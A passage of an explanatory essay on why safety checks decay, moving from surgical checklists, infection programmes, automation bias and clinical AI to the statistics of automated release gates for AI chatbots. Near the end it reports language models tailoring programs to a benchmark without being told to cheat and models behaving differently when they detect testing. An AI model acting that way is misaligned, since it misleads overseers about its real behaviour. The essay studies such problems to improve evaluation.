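The pattern of ticks suggests that the nurses weren't recording what they heard. In 31 of the operations, the nurse ticked the same 12 of the 15 sign-in items. In the other 14, most of the items concerning the anaesthetist were blank. On the video, no team covered more than 60 per cent of the sign-in.

Møller and colleagues also found that 86 per cent of the people in the room had stopped other work to listen at the start of the sign in, 77 per cent during the time out and 66 per cent during the sign out. Half of the time outs, which have eight items, took about 40 seconds or less. The study covered one theatre, mostly during planned daytime operations, and the staff had agreed to be filmed. They had worked with the cameras for nearly a year, so being filmed probably did not improve their behaviour, but if it did, ordinary practice is worse than these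 figures.

Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012), in *Implementing a surgical checklist*, had found a similar gap at a children's hospital. The hospital's records showed full compliance, but teams typically carried out only four of 13 items. Levy and colleagues blamed the way the hospital had introduced the checklist. In *Multifaceted interventions improve adherence to the surgical checklist*, Rogers, Kao and colleagues (2014), including several of the same researchers, described an attempt to fix the problem. According to ECRI (2014), a patient-safety organisation, adherence rose from 30 to 96 per cent of operations over two years. Staff helped to adapt the list, and the hospital spelled out what each item required and how to run the check. It had previously expected surgeons to lead the checklist without specifying their role.

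Gagliardi, Straus and colleagues (2014) interviewed 51 nurses, surgeons and anaesthetists for *Multiple Interacting Factors Influence Adherence, and Outcomes Associated with Surgical Safety Checklists*. They found that teams went through the surgical checklist inconsistently and often documented it as complete when it wasn't. Their co-author David Urbach had to rely on hospitals' own reports of 98 per cent compliance in his Ontario study. Colorado hospitals also reported that the checklist was standard practice, but a survey suggested otherwise, so Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) sent trained observers to ten hospitals for *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*.

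*Beyond compliance* (Habtie and colleagues, 2025) pooled 13 observational studies. Surgical teams used the checklist in 73 per cent of cases (95 per cent confidence interval 62 to 85) and completed it in 51 per cent (37 to 66). These averages are shaky because only eight of the studies measured completeness, and results varied so much between studies that removing one could noticeably shift the pooled figure. The paper concludes that fewer than half of operations worldwide fully follow the checklist, which its own estimate of 51 per cent doesn't support. The studies do support the more modest point that teams don't always complete the checklist when they use it, so hospitals that report only how often it is used are leaving out a good deal.

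Researchers have often not recorded whether people pay attention when they use a checklist. In *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), Armstrong and colleagues reviewed 300 studies covering more than seven million operations. Only 38 per cent of the studies described how teams went through the list. In those that did, the checklist was more clearly linked to communication and safety culture among staff than to complications or deaths. So most studies of whether surgical checklists save lives can't show whether staff were listening when the team read the list out.

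### How a check wears down

Some researchers have watched a surgical checklist become routine. *Practical challenges of introducing WHO surgical checklist*, an account of a British pilot programme, reports that teams got faster with practice and shortened the questions to single words, such as "antibiotics". One team knew the list so well that it ran the checks from memory. The researchers took this as a sign of good coordination, but because the team sometimes left items out, they urged it to go back to the paper checklist.

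Their mixed reaction is reasonable, because an expert team and a bored one can sound much the same during a routine check. A surgeon who hears "antibiotics" may think about the patient's allergy and the time of the last dose, or may say yes without considering either.

In other places people stop doing the check. *Implementation of the WHO Surgical Safety Checklist in an Ethiopian Referral Hospital* reports that the share of operations under general anaesthetic with a checklist on file fell from 89 per cent in May 2012, soon after staff had been trained, to 18 per cent in November. The evaluators had to leave 46 undated forms out of the monthly figures, so the true rates were higher. If all of those forms came from the last three months, the rate for that period would have been 71 per cent, still well below May's. So there was probably some decline, but it may have been much smaller than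 the published figures show.

The sign out seems to lapse most easily. In Copenhagen every team did at least part of the sign in and the time out, but nine of the 45 skipped the sign out. *Comparing compliance with the WHO surgical safety checklist and complication rates* cites an Australian study in which teams used the checklist at the start of 99 per cent of operations and at the end of 2 per cent. The paper suggests that the sign out suffers because it isn't linked to a specific event. The time out comes just before the incision, which nobody can overlook, whereas an operation ends gradually, with people leaving at different times. An automated gate has an advantage here because the release software starts it whenever somebody proposes a change.

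### Michigan and England

The Michigan programme against central-line infections asked doctors to follow five steps that most of them already knew. It also made the steps hard to complete without thinking. A doctor who skipped one could expect a colleague to stop the procedure, except in an emergency. The teams received a monthly count of their patients' infections and a quarterly infection rate.

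The usual measure is infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one day with a central line in place for one patient. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost, Needham and colleagues, 2006) reported that the mean rate fell from 7.7 before the programme to 2.3 in the first three months afterwards, and to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The median fell from 2.7 to zero, so at least half the units were recording no infections in a quarter. A later paper, *Sustaining reductions in catheter related bloodstream infections in Michigan intensive care units*, reported that units that stayed in the project kept their rates low. If the fall had come only from staff's excitement about something new, the rates should have risen again.

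The study had no comparison group. Every team wanted to take part and to choose when to start, so Pronovost and colleagues could not assign starting dates at random. Of the 103 units, 48 supplied no figures from before the programme, 40 of them because they had started it immediately. The missing figures don't seem to have created the result, because the infection rate fell even more in the 53 units with continuous data, by about 85 per cent compared with 66 per cent overall.

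From 2009 to 2011, a British government agency ran a similar programme in England called Matching Michigan. Nearly all of the country's intensive care units took part, joining in four groups at different times. In *‘Matching Michigan’*, Bion, Richardson and colleagues reported that the rate in adult units fell by 60 per cent, from 3.7 infections per 1,000 catheter-days in the first group to 1.48 across all the groups after 20 months. The final rate was almost exactly the same as Michigan's.

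However, units still waiting to join the programme were improving as quickly as those already in it. Each new group started with about the infection rate that the previous group had reached after training. Infection rates fell no faster after staff were trained. Infections that patients had caught before reaching intensive care, which the programme didn't try to prevent, fell in parallel. The British government had been pressing hospitals to control infections since the mid-2000s and had promoted nearly the same list of steps since 2007. Bion and colleagues concluded that most of the improvement was probably part of this wider trend.

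A before-and-after comparison like Michigan's would have made the English programme look like a success too. The Michigan programme may still have worked, since a drop from 7.7 to 2.3 within months is steep for a background trend, and the randomised trial outside Michigan also found an effect. But American infection rates had been falling since about 1990, so some of Michigan's improvement would probably have happened without the programme. The English comparison is also imperfect, because the waiting units knew what was coming and may have started early. *Bloodstream Infections in Critical Care Units in England* also notes that English units varied a good deal in how they detected and reported infections.

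### What staff did in the English units

Mary Dixon-Woods and her colleagues investigated why the English programme had added so little. They spent about 910 hours observing staff in 19 units, 17 of which were taking part, and interviewed 98 people. *Explaining Matching Michigan* reports that the programme transformed one unit, boosted existing efforts in five, and changed little in the other 11.

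Only eight of the 17 units understood that staff were meant to go through the checklist while inserting a line. In the others, people treated it as an audit form to fill in afterwards, if they used it at all. Only two units consistently used it as intended. Hygiene was still mostly very good. Staff washed their hands and disinfected the patient's skin, and most units used full sterile drapes. They had learned the steps over years of earlier campaigns and no longer needed a reminder.

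Some safety steps should be routine. An intensive care unit is safer when staff wash their hands without having to think about it. Routine becomes dangerous when people no longer notice that a step has failed or doesn't suit the case.

The transformed unit shows what the checklist could add. Its staff believed they had no particular problem until they collected their infection figures, which were far worse than anyone had realised. A consultant arranged for a senior nurse to watch each insertion and encouraged her to interrupt. The consultants let nurses watch them too, so that junior doctors would see that the rules applied to everyone. In another unit, a junior doctor described inserting lines with only a pair of gloves because the consultant on duty insisted. A checklist could hardly have helped there unless somebody was allowed to contradict the consultant.

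Measuring infections did not always make people more attentive. Some units with high rates dismissed the figures as bad data. Others took low rates as proof that they had nothing to change, although they hadn't always collected the data carefully enough to know. A senior nurse said that emails from hospital managers demanding the figures made people "go back to just tick boxing". Low rates ended discussion in these units, much as passing an automated check can end it in a release team.

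Dixon-Woods and colleagues visited each unit for a limited time and did not audit practice systematically, so they may have misjudged some units or missed later changes. One of them, Julian Bion, had also been the programme's senior clinical lead. Nobody did similar fieldwork during the Michigan programme, so explanations of why it worked better there are partly reconstructed after the fact.

### When the machine stays silent

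People in these hospitals neglected the check itself, but when a machine does the checking, people are more likely to neglect whatever it doesn't check. Psychologists call it complacency when someone watches a system less closely because it usually works. Automation bias is the tendency to use a machine's output instead of looking for oneself. It can make people miss a problem that the machine hasn't reported (an error of omission) or follow the machine when it is wrong (an error of commission).

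Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured both kinds of error in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students carried out a simulated flight task that included watching gauges and responding to certain readings. Some had only the gauges, while others also had an automated aid that announced when a response was needed. Students with the aid knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

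On six occasions the gauges showed an event that the aid did not report. Students with the aid missed 41 per cent of these events, compared with 3 per cent for students without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about 65 per cent of the time, even though the gauges contradicted it.

The aid could still have reduced the number of missed events overall. Suppose people respond to every event an aid flags and miss 41 per cent of those it doesn't. If the aid fails to flag 5 per cent of events, people miss about 2 per cent in total, slightly fewer than the 3 per cent they would miss alone. If it fails to flag 10 per cent, they miss about 4 per cent and would do better without it. People probably watch less carefully the more reliable an aid seems, in which case the calculation overstates the benefit of good aids.

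The experiment is directly relevant to the view that a person should approve every release a gate has passed, because the students were much more likely to miss a problem when the aid had missed it too. They had the right information in front of them but overlooked it because nothing had prompted them to look. However, they were students rather than pilots, and their mistakes put no lives at risk. They also used the aid only briefly, so the experiment provides little evidence about how attention changes over months of daily use.

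### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

Colonoscopy provides evidence from real work. Some doctors use AI software that marks suspected polyps, which are growths in the bowel, on the screen during the examination. One measure of a doctor's skill is the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma, a type of polyp that can turn into cancer.

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres performed without AI in the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4 per cent of 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of 648 afterwards. The difference was 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5), and detection was still lower after adjustment for other factors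 (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

One explanation is that the doctors had come to rely on the software to show them where to look and searched less thoroughly without it. But the examinations were not randomly assigned, and three months is a short time. Differences in the patients or the season between the two periods may have affected the result. The review calls the finding an early signal, which seems right.

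A newer trial in Norway, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, which they performed first without AI, then with it, then without it again. It measured the share of examinations in which the doctor found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. For the six experienced doctors, this share hardly changed across the three periods (28.3, 26.7 and 27.2 per cent). For the seven less experienced doctors, it rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between individual doctors, the less experienced group's results after AI were almost the same as before it (odds ratio 1.03, interval 0.79 to 1.34).

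The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced doctors in Norway, who most resemble those in Poland, the odds ratio after AI was 0.93, with an interval from 0.76 to 1.12. Both studies are compatible with a 15 or 20 per cent reduction in the odds. Three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the final phase, so the result for that group depends mainly on the other four. The group had also gained well over a year of practice by then, which could have hidden some loss of skill.

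AI might even teach people where to look. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained without it. But the study included only six doctors, and two groups of three could easily differ in talent. Together, the colonoscopy studies do not settle the question, and the strongest warning comes from the study with the weaker design.

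### Mammography

A much larger trial shows that adding AI can improve detection when people continue to do the work. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results of a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to have their mammograms read in one of two ways. In the usual system, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score and marked suspicious areas. Two radiologists then read the mammograms with the highest scores, and one radiologist read each of the rest.

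Screening with AI detected 80.5 per cent of cancers, compared with 73.8 per cent without it, and produced no more false alarms. In interim results, radiologists had 44 per cent fewer readings to do.

The most useful figure for judging complacency is the number of interval cancers, those found between one screening and the next. The AI group had 12 per cent fewer of them, a difference that could be due to chance. If radiologists had paid less attention whenever the software gave a low score, they would have missed more cancers, and some of those would have appeared later as interval cancers. So the trial shows no sign that any harm from complacency outweighed the software's benefit.

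The trial can't show that the radiologists stayed as alert as before, because it compared two whole systems. They might have searched each image less carefully while the software more than made up for it. Unlike the colonoscopy studies, the trial also didn't test how well clinicians performed after the software was switched off. Still, a health service cares mainly about how many cancers it finds, and the AI group found more.

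### A check that runs when nobody is there

All the hospital evidence concerns checks that involve people far more than a software gate does. Surgical checklists are meant to make people stop and talk, and *A qualitative study of speaking out about patient safety concerns* describes the English infection checklist as partly a way to help staff challenge poor practice. A CI gate runs on a server, and if the version passes, nobody needs to stop, speak or even know that the test ran.

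Automating a routine check mostly improves the test itself. A properly built gate can't record a test that never ran, and it runs as reliably after six months as on the first day.

Both problems return when a company adds a human step. Suppose the online pharmacy requires a pharmacist to confirm before each release that they have read the failed replies. The pharmacist reads them carefully for the first few releases, but after 40 releases in which the failures were harmless, they may glance at the total and click "confirmed". The log will look the same as it did in the first week. To detect the change, the pharmacy would need an equivalent of the Copenhagen cameras, such as occasionally adding a plainly dangerous reply to the failures and checking whether the pharmacist objects.

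A gate also gives a junior engineer no chance to say that the children's questions look wrong. If complications in Norway fell partly because teams talked more, a company that installs a gate and cancels its release meeting loses that part of the benefit and may keep only the equivalent of the antibiotics.

The infection programmes are a better guide for software companies, because their main lessons concern the organisation around the check. The English unit that changed most had been shocked by its own results and gave a nurse permission to interrupt her seniors. A software company can show teams their own results and let junior staff interrupt senior staff, with or without a gate. It should also expect a gate to add little where teams already test thoroughly, as happened in most of the English units. It shouldn't credit the gate with improvements that teams without one are making at the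 same speed.

The effect that Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found applies to release gates, but its size doesn't carry over. Their students could see the gauges and had been told to watch them, yet they missed two in five of the events that the aid didn't announce. A release manager who sees only a score of 95 per cent has no equivalent of the gauges to check. Companies often introduce gates so that nobody has to watch each release. In those cases there may be little attention left to lose, and a false pass will reach customers unless somebody has the job of looking for it.

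The colonoscopy results matter only for people who used to do the checking themselves and may have to do it again. An example is a pharmacist who stops reading replies once the gate takes over and is then asked to judge a doubtful version. The evidence that such skills fade is too weak to base plans on, but a company could guard against the risk with little effort by having the pharmacist mark a few dozen replies by hand each month before seeing the gate's scores.

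The Swedish trial depended on two conditions that an ordinary gate lacks. A radiologist still looked at every mammogram, including those the software rated safe, and the cancers that screening missed were found within a couple of years. To approximate these conditions, the pharmacy would have to pay someone to read a sample of the replies that passed, and it would have to trace each customer complaint back to the version that caused it.

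## What a pass or a fail can tell

When the online pharmacy's gate opens, the release manager learns only that the new version scored at least 95 per cent. The result doesn't show which replies failed, how dangerous they were, or whether the version would pass again on a different set of questions.

### How often a poor version passes

Let n be the number of tests, k the number of acceptable replies and θ the threshold. The gate's rule is then:

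pass if k/n ≥ θ

The score k/n only estimates the version's true pass rate, the share of acceptable replies it would give if the pharmacy could test it on every question of the same kind. Suppose the true rate is 93 per cent and the gate requires 95 per cent on 100 independent tests. This version isn't good enough. On average it gets seven replies wrong, but the number varies with the luck of the draw, and the gate opens whenever it is five or fewer:

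P(pass) = Σ C(100, j) × 0.07^j × 0.93^(100 − j), for j = 0 to 5, ≈ 0.29

The poor version therefore passes about 29 per cent of the time. If the team may test it up to three times, with fresh questions each time, and releases it as soon as it passes, the chance of release rises to 1 − 0.71³, or about 64 per cent.

This can happen without any cheating. Programmers are used to rerunning failed tests because some tests of ordinary software are "flaky", meaning they pass or fail at random with no change to the code. Bhardwaj cites research that attributes 2 to 16 per cent of test failures in large projects to flaky tests. Rerunning the same 100 questions does little harm if the model makes the same mistakes every time, since the score barely changes. If its replies vary a lot from run to run, rerunning can be almost as bad as drawing new questions.

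A pass is still evidence. A better version, with a true rate of 97 per cent, passes the same gate 92 per cent of the time, so a pass is about three times as likely from the good version as from the poor one. With three attempts, the good version nearly always gets through and the ratio shrinks to about one and a half. How far to trust a pass also depends on what teams usually submit. Suppose 1,000 versions reach the gate, and nine in ten are good:

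| True pass rate | Versions | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 97% | 900 | 827 | 73 |
| 93% | 100 | 29 | 71 |

About 3 per cent of the versions that pass are poor, compared with 10 per cent of all versions tested. But half of the blocked versions are fine, so an engineer who blames a fail on bad luck is right about half the time.

Raising the threshold reduces one error but increases the other. At 97 per cent, the poor version passes 7 per cent of the time, but the gate blocks the good version 35 per cent of the time, up from 8 per cent. A larger test reduces both errors. With 1,000 questions and the threshold back at 95 per cent, the poor version passes less than 1 per cent of the time and the good version almost always passes.

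Small tests are least useful when a version is close to the threshold. In one of Bhardwaj's examples, 90 per cent of a version's runs succeed and the threshold is 85 per cent. Luck could still explain the margin after 50 or even 100 runs. It takes 200 to be reasonably sure that the version is above the threshold.

### Harms too rare for the test

For the worst replies, such as a fatal dose, the pharmacy would want no failures, but a clean result on a small test is weaker evidence than it looks. If a harmful reply has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5 per cent and solving for p gives roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This result is called the rule of three, and it means that after n tests without a failure, a true failure rate of up to about 3/n is still plausible at the usual 95 per cent confidence.

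*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or complications. Drug regulators also use it for side effects that did not appear in a trial.

If none of the pharmacy's 200 test replies contains a dangerous dose, the true rate could still be 1.5 per cent. At that rate, a chatbot answering 10,000 such questions a day would give 150 dangerous replies. To bring the upper limit down to one in 10,000, the pharmacy would need 30,000 tests without a failure. The limit is higher for any smaller group of questions within the test. If the chatbot correctly answers all 20 questions about children, its failure rate on such questions could still be about 14 per cent.

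The true rate may be far below the limit. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide for people who monitor drug safety, warns that the rule can make an unobserved side effect look more common than it is. The rule also assumes the test would have detected the harm. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises anyone reading "no serious adverse effects" to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied, and for how long.

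Most safety tests of language models check one or a few replies per question. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sampled 10,000 replies to each of 313 harmful requests from each of five fairly small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely reply was harmful for 1.6 per cent of the requests, but at least one of its 10,000 sampled replies was harmful for 74.0 per cent of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the figure rose from 0.3 to 17.9 per cent.

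A language model judged these replies, and it had 10,000 chances per request to be wrong. If it wrongly flagged one harmless reply in 10,000, it would mark 63 per cent of the requests as having a harmful answer, even if the model being tested never gave one. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were much rarer than that, unless they depended on the tested model's style. So most of Llama's increase is probably real. Few people would ask the same question 10,000 times, but a popular chatbot receives many similar questions from different people.

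Testers can also find such failures without brute force. Angell and colleagues make a copy of the model that is more likely to misbehave, collect its replies, and weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it. With 500 replies they could estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000. They also found that harmless-looking changes to a request's wording could shift the probability by several orders of magnitude, so a precise estimate for one wording may be of little use for another.

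*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely each test question is to produce a harmful reply, then extrapolates from the ten riskiest to forecast the risk from a much larger number of questions. For misuse, 86 per cent of its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk when it used 900 questions to forecast the risk from 90,000. That is useful for planning but too imprecise for a gate with a single cut-off.

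*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) applies this kind of forecast to real user prompts marked as toxic. For all eleven models tested, the forecast underestimated the chance that a reply would start with an offensive word. In theory, the forecast can be far too low whenever users send a rare kind of question that the test set lacks.

### Thirty-eight runs of one gate

Few companies publish what their gates decide. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, followed one for four weeks, during which it ran 38 times on more than 20 releases of a marketing assistant. The assistant consisted of eight cooperating AI agents, and only the company's own staff were using it. The gate had five measures:

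| Measure | Threshold | Range over 38 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without a fault | at least 80% | 91.5–100% |
| Context kept over several turns | at least 90% | 100% |
| Response time (95% of replies are faster) | under 15 seconds | 8.0–14.6 seconds |
| Safety tests passed | at least 95% | 96–100% |
| Answers that cite evidence, where needed | at least 80% | 50–100% |

Maiorano set some thresholds well below the system's usual level. Before the study, the assistant completed 92 to 95 per cent of its tasks and cited evidence in 88 to 95 per cent of the answers that needed it. The 80 per cent threshold left room for ordinary variation and for harder questions later, but a build (a version assembled for testing) could lose 12 points of task success and still be released, so a gate like this detects a collapse but lets a gradual decline through.

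The gate promoted a build if it met all five thresholds, rolled it back if any measure fell below 70 per cent of its threshold, and otherwise held it for the engineers. It promoted 36 builds, rolled back two and held none. Both rollbacks came in the first two runs, when only half of the answers that needed evidence cited any.

Maiorano then did an ablation, working out what the gate would have decided with one measure missing. Without the evidence measure, the gate would have promoted both builds that it rolled back. Removing the safety measure would have changed none of the 38 decisions.

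The safety tests may have blocked no build because no build had a new safety fault, so their record doesn't justify dropping them. But every build that faced the same set of questions got the same safety score: 97 per cent in all nine runs with 59 questions, 98 per cent in all four with 88, and 96 per cent in all eight with 106. The assistant's safety filter may never have changed, or the tests may have been too coarse to register a change. Some safety tests failed in nearly every run, and the gate let the build through because it tolerated a 5 per cent failure rate.

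If 38 builds had no serious safety fault, a fault rate of up to 8 per cent would still be plausible by the rule of three. That limit is too low here because some runs repeated the same release and nobody had checked that the tests would detect such a fault.

The ablation also can't show how many bad builds got past the full gate. It counts as severe failures only the two builds that the full gate rejected, so the full gate misses none by definition. Maiorano reports that no promoted build later triggered a rollback, but that result came from the same gate. The assistant had no outside customers, whose complaints might have revealed what the gate missed.

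As a small outside check on the gate, two people and an LLM judge marked the replies in 60 test cases without knowing the gate's verdicts. Of the 40 that had passed, the LLM judge rejected nine, for faults such as breaking off or describing product features that didn't exist. It accepted 13 of the 20 that had failed, but most of those 20 had failed for slowness, which the markers couldn't see from the text. One person agreed with the gate on 67 per cent of cases and the other on 63 per cent, which is little or no better than chance given how often each accepted a reply.

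Maiorano interprets the disagreement to mean that the gate and the judge cover different faults. That is fair for the slow replies, but the nine rejected passes are harder to excuse in a system with a reported average task success of 98 per cent, and they suggest that the gate's definition of success was too generous. These results all come from one system, tested on questions its own team wrote, so the proportions may be quite different elsewhere.

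### Telling a worse version from an unlucky one

When a gate compares a new version with the one already in service, both scores are uncertain, and the difference between them is more uncertain than either. Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues (2026), in *AGO AI Quality Gate*, describe a gate that an IT consulting firm uses for systems that answer questions from a client's documents. Like Bhardwaj's regression test, it looks for a drop larger than a chosen margin δ, but it calculates how probable such a drop is:

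ρ = P(p_B < p_A − δ | data)

Here p_A and p_B are the true pass rates of the old and new versions, δ is normally three percentage points, and ρ is the regression risk. Before any tests, the gate treats every pass rate from 0 to 100 per cent as equally likely. After k passes in n tests, the plausible rates follow a Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k) distribution, a bell-like curve that narrows as n grows. The software draws many random pairs of rates, one from each version's curve, and ρ is the share of pairs in which the new version is worse by more than δ. If the questions fall into categories, the gate does this for each category and combines the results by weight.

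Suppose the pharmacy's old version gave 195 acceptable replies out of 200 and the new one gives 191. The observed drop is two percentage points, and ρ is about 0.3. AGO blocks a release at 0.8 or above and normally sends it to human review from 0.5, so this one would pass.

Zeloni and colleagues tested the gate in a simulation, in which they knew the true rates. The new version was five points worse than the old one, the same, or five points better, and each run had between 20 and 200 tests. They compared a naive gate, which releases the new version if its score is no more than three points below the old one, with a stricter setting of AGO that calls for review from 0.4. The results for the largest test were:

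| True change | Naive gate releases | Stricter gate releases | Stricter gate sends to review | Stricter gate blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 points worse | 29.3% | 22.2% | 41.6% | 36.2% |
| None | 82.1% | 76.2% | 21.1% | 2.7% |
| 5 points better | 99.8% | 99.4% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

Across all test sizes, the naive gate released 29.3 to 41.8 per cent of the worse versions, and the stricter gate released 22.2 to 35.1 per cent. But the stricter gate blocked or sent to review 23.8 to 48.6 per cent of the unchanged versions, compared with 17.9 to 43.7 per cent for the naive gate.

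The improvement is modest, and the formula itself may account for little of it. With AGO's normal setting, which calls for review from 0.5, the gate released 29.8 to 43.9 per cent of the worse versions, no better than the naive gate. This is to be expected, because a ρ above 0.5 means that the new version is more likely than not to be over three points worse, which is usually the case when its score is over three points lower. The stricter setting works because it tolerates less of a drop. By a rough calculation, with 200 tests it behaves much like a naive gate with a limit of two points instead of three. Zeloni and colleagues did not test a stricter naive gate, so the simulation can't show whether the formula works any better than simply lowering that limit.

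The formula does show how uncertain the result is. With 20 tests, the average ρ was 0.53 for the worse versions and 0.42 for the unchanged ones, so the gate could barely distinguish them. With 200 tests, the averages were 0.64 and 0.25. A manager who sees a ρ of 0.45 at least knows that the test was largely inconclusive, which a simple pass would not show.

AGO's treatment of missing results is a clearer improvement. Suppose 20 of the pharmacy's 200 tests time out and 171 of the other 180 replies are acceptable. A script that ignores the missing results reports exactly 95 per cent and opens the gate. If all 20 would have failed, the true score is 85.5 per cent. AGO never counts missing evidence as a pass. The version goes to a person, or the gate marks it as impossible to evaluate. The same applies when the LLM judge returns something unusable. The software doesn't record that as a zero,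 because the score would then look the same whether the judge had failed or the reply was terrible.

### When the scorer is wrong

The calculations so far assume that somebody marks each reply correctly. An LLM judge often doesn't, and running more tests can't correct for that. Suppose a judge accepts every good reply but also half of the bad ones. A version with a true pass rate of 93 per cent appears to pass 96.5 per cent of the time. On 100 tests, its chance of meeting a 95 per cent threshold rises from 29 to 86 per cent. On 10,000 tests, it is almost certain to meet it.

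Zeloni and colleagues measured how well two OpenAI models could judge whether an answer stuck to its source documents, using 1,200 answers with reference labels from a public collection. The cheaper model, gpt-4.1-nano, scored a randomly chosen faithful answer above a randomly chosen unfaithful one 60 per cent of the time (95 per cent confidence interval 57 to 63), where chance would give 50 per cent. The more expensive gpt-4o did so 78 per cent of the time (76 to 81).

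Nothing in the cheap judge's output revealed this. It returned every score in the correct format, with a plausible explanation. Automated checks usually look for malformed output, which this judge never produced. An engineer who read a few of the explanations would probably have found them convincing.

The better judge, gpt-4o, scored 88 per cent on one group of questions but 62 per cent on legal contracts. Its pass or fail marks on another group, emanual, were close to useless at the threshold the gate used. A company that checked gpt-4o on one subject and then used it on another could be badly misled.

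Both models are old by late 2026, and newer ones may judge considerably better. Some of the apparent mistakes may also be errors in the reference labels, which came from language models that researchers had calibrated against people. These caveats affect the percentages more than the practical conclusion. A company can't tell how accurate its judge is just by looking at its output, so it has to compare that output with answers that people have marked.

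### Using the same test again

A test set also becomes less informative each time it is reused. When the pharmacy blocks a version, the engineers use the result to decide what to change before they resubmit it. After enough rounds, the chatbot may do well on these 200 questions but no better on the questions patients ask. Statisticians call this overfitting, and it can happen even if the engineers never see the questions.

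Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues (2019), in *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci*, worked out how much a bare pass or fail can leak. After H results there are 2^H possible histories, and a developer could react differently to each. To keep the score reliable whatever the developer does, the number of test examples must be at least

n = (H × ln 2 + ln(1/r)) / 2e²

where e is the acceptable error in the score and r is the acceptable chance of exceeding it. For 32 uses, an error of five percentage points and a chance of one in 10,000, the company needs 6,279 examples. For an error of one point it needs 156,955. By the same formula, the pharmacy's 200 questions would guarantee the score only to within about 28 points.

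This is a worst case, in which the developer extracts everything possible from each result. Overfitting has been milder in practice. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (Allouah and Duchi, 2026) cites an analysis of more than 100 machine-learning competitions that found little serious overfitting, although competitors had used the same hidden tests repeatedly. A common explanation is that developers react only to clear improvements on the best score so far, and so learn little from the other results.

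Allouah and Duchi argue that this protection weakens when a test reports several scores, as safety tests often do, because a system can be the best in many ways. In their experiments on language-model benchmarks, an attacker submitted thousands of slightly different systems and used the published results to build a winner. An attacker who saw only a single overall score came first on the reused questions but not on fresh ones in an average of 49 per cent of trials. An attacker who saw results for each task did so in 95 per cent. They leave open how often the problem arises in ordinary development, where few teams submit thousands of versions by hand.

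In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026) had a language model improve a program that classifies forest types. The model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds, and the researchers used the same test set every time to decide which to keep. Under the least reliable method, 20.7 per cent of the changes that passed brought no improvement on fresh data. Most of these errors must have been small, because the final program was almost seven percentage points better than the first, and the reused test overstated the gain by only about half a point. Such errors matter more at a safety gate, because a release that gives worse doses for children reaches parents before a later version can correct it.

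Sun and colleagues eliminated the false promotions in their experiment by telling the model only whether a change had passed, not the scores, and by requiring stronger evidence as the rounds went on. The final program was about as good as the one produced by the best of the other methods.

Optimisation can also exploit a test more directly. *Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that leading language models, when asked to write programs that do well on a benchmark, tailored the programs to the benchmark's particular settings without being told to cheat. A model may also behave differently when it can detect that it is being tested, and a pass is then weak evidence of how it will treat users.

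### Improving the gate

The easiest improvement is to count every attempt instead of only the best one. If the pharmacy allows three tries at 100 questions, it can add the results together and require 285 acceptable replies out of 300. The version with a true rate of 93 per cent then passes about 10 per cent of the time instead of 64.

It should also put more of its tests where a mistake would do the most harm. It should include enough children's questions to make a separate threshold meaningful, and many repeated attempts at any question where one bad reply could kill someone. Questions about opening hours need far less testing because a clumsy answer does little harm.

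When comparing two versions, it helps to give both the same questions and look only at those where the results differ, as Sun and colleagues do. Suppose the new version gets four questions wrong that the old one got right, and fixes none. If the versions were equally good, all four differences would favour the old one by chance one time in 16, so the result is statistically inconclusive. But a pharmacist can read the four replies in a few minutes.

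A company can test the gate as well as the model. Bhardwaj adapts a technique from software engineering called mutation testing, in which engineers damage a working system, such as by altering its instructions or disabling a tool, and count how many of the damaged versions the tests detect. Maiorano's company could have weakened its assistant's safety filter on purpose. If the safety score had stayed at 97 per cent, the company would have known the tests were too coarse.

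Judges need a similar check. Zeloni and colleagues require two people to independently mark at least 100 answers, including a fair number of bad and borderline ones, before a judge's scores can count towards serious decisions. They repeat the check whenever the judge changes, including when its supplier updates the model. Test sets wear out with reuse, so Renggli and colleagues' software warns the team once it has used a set the planned number of times. The developers can then use the old questions for practice.

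Companies could also record more than a pass or a fail. Bhardwaj condenses each run of an AI agent into a short list of numbers describing what it did, such as which tools it used. In his experiments, this method detected 86 per cent of regressions in cases where pass/fail results detected none. But a change in behaviour may be harmless, so somebody still has to find out what it means.
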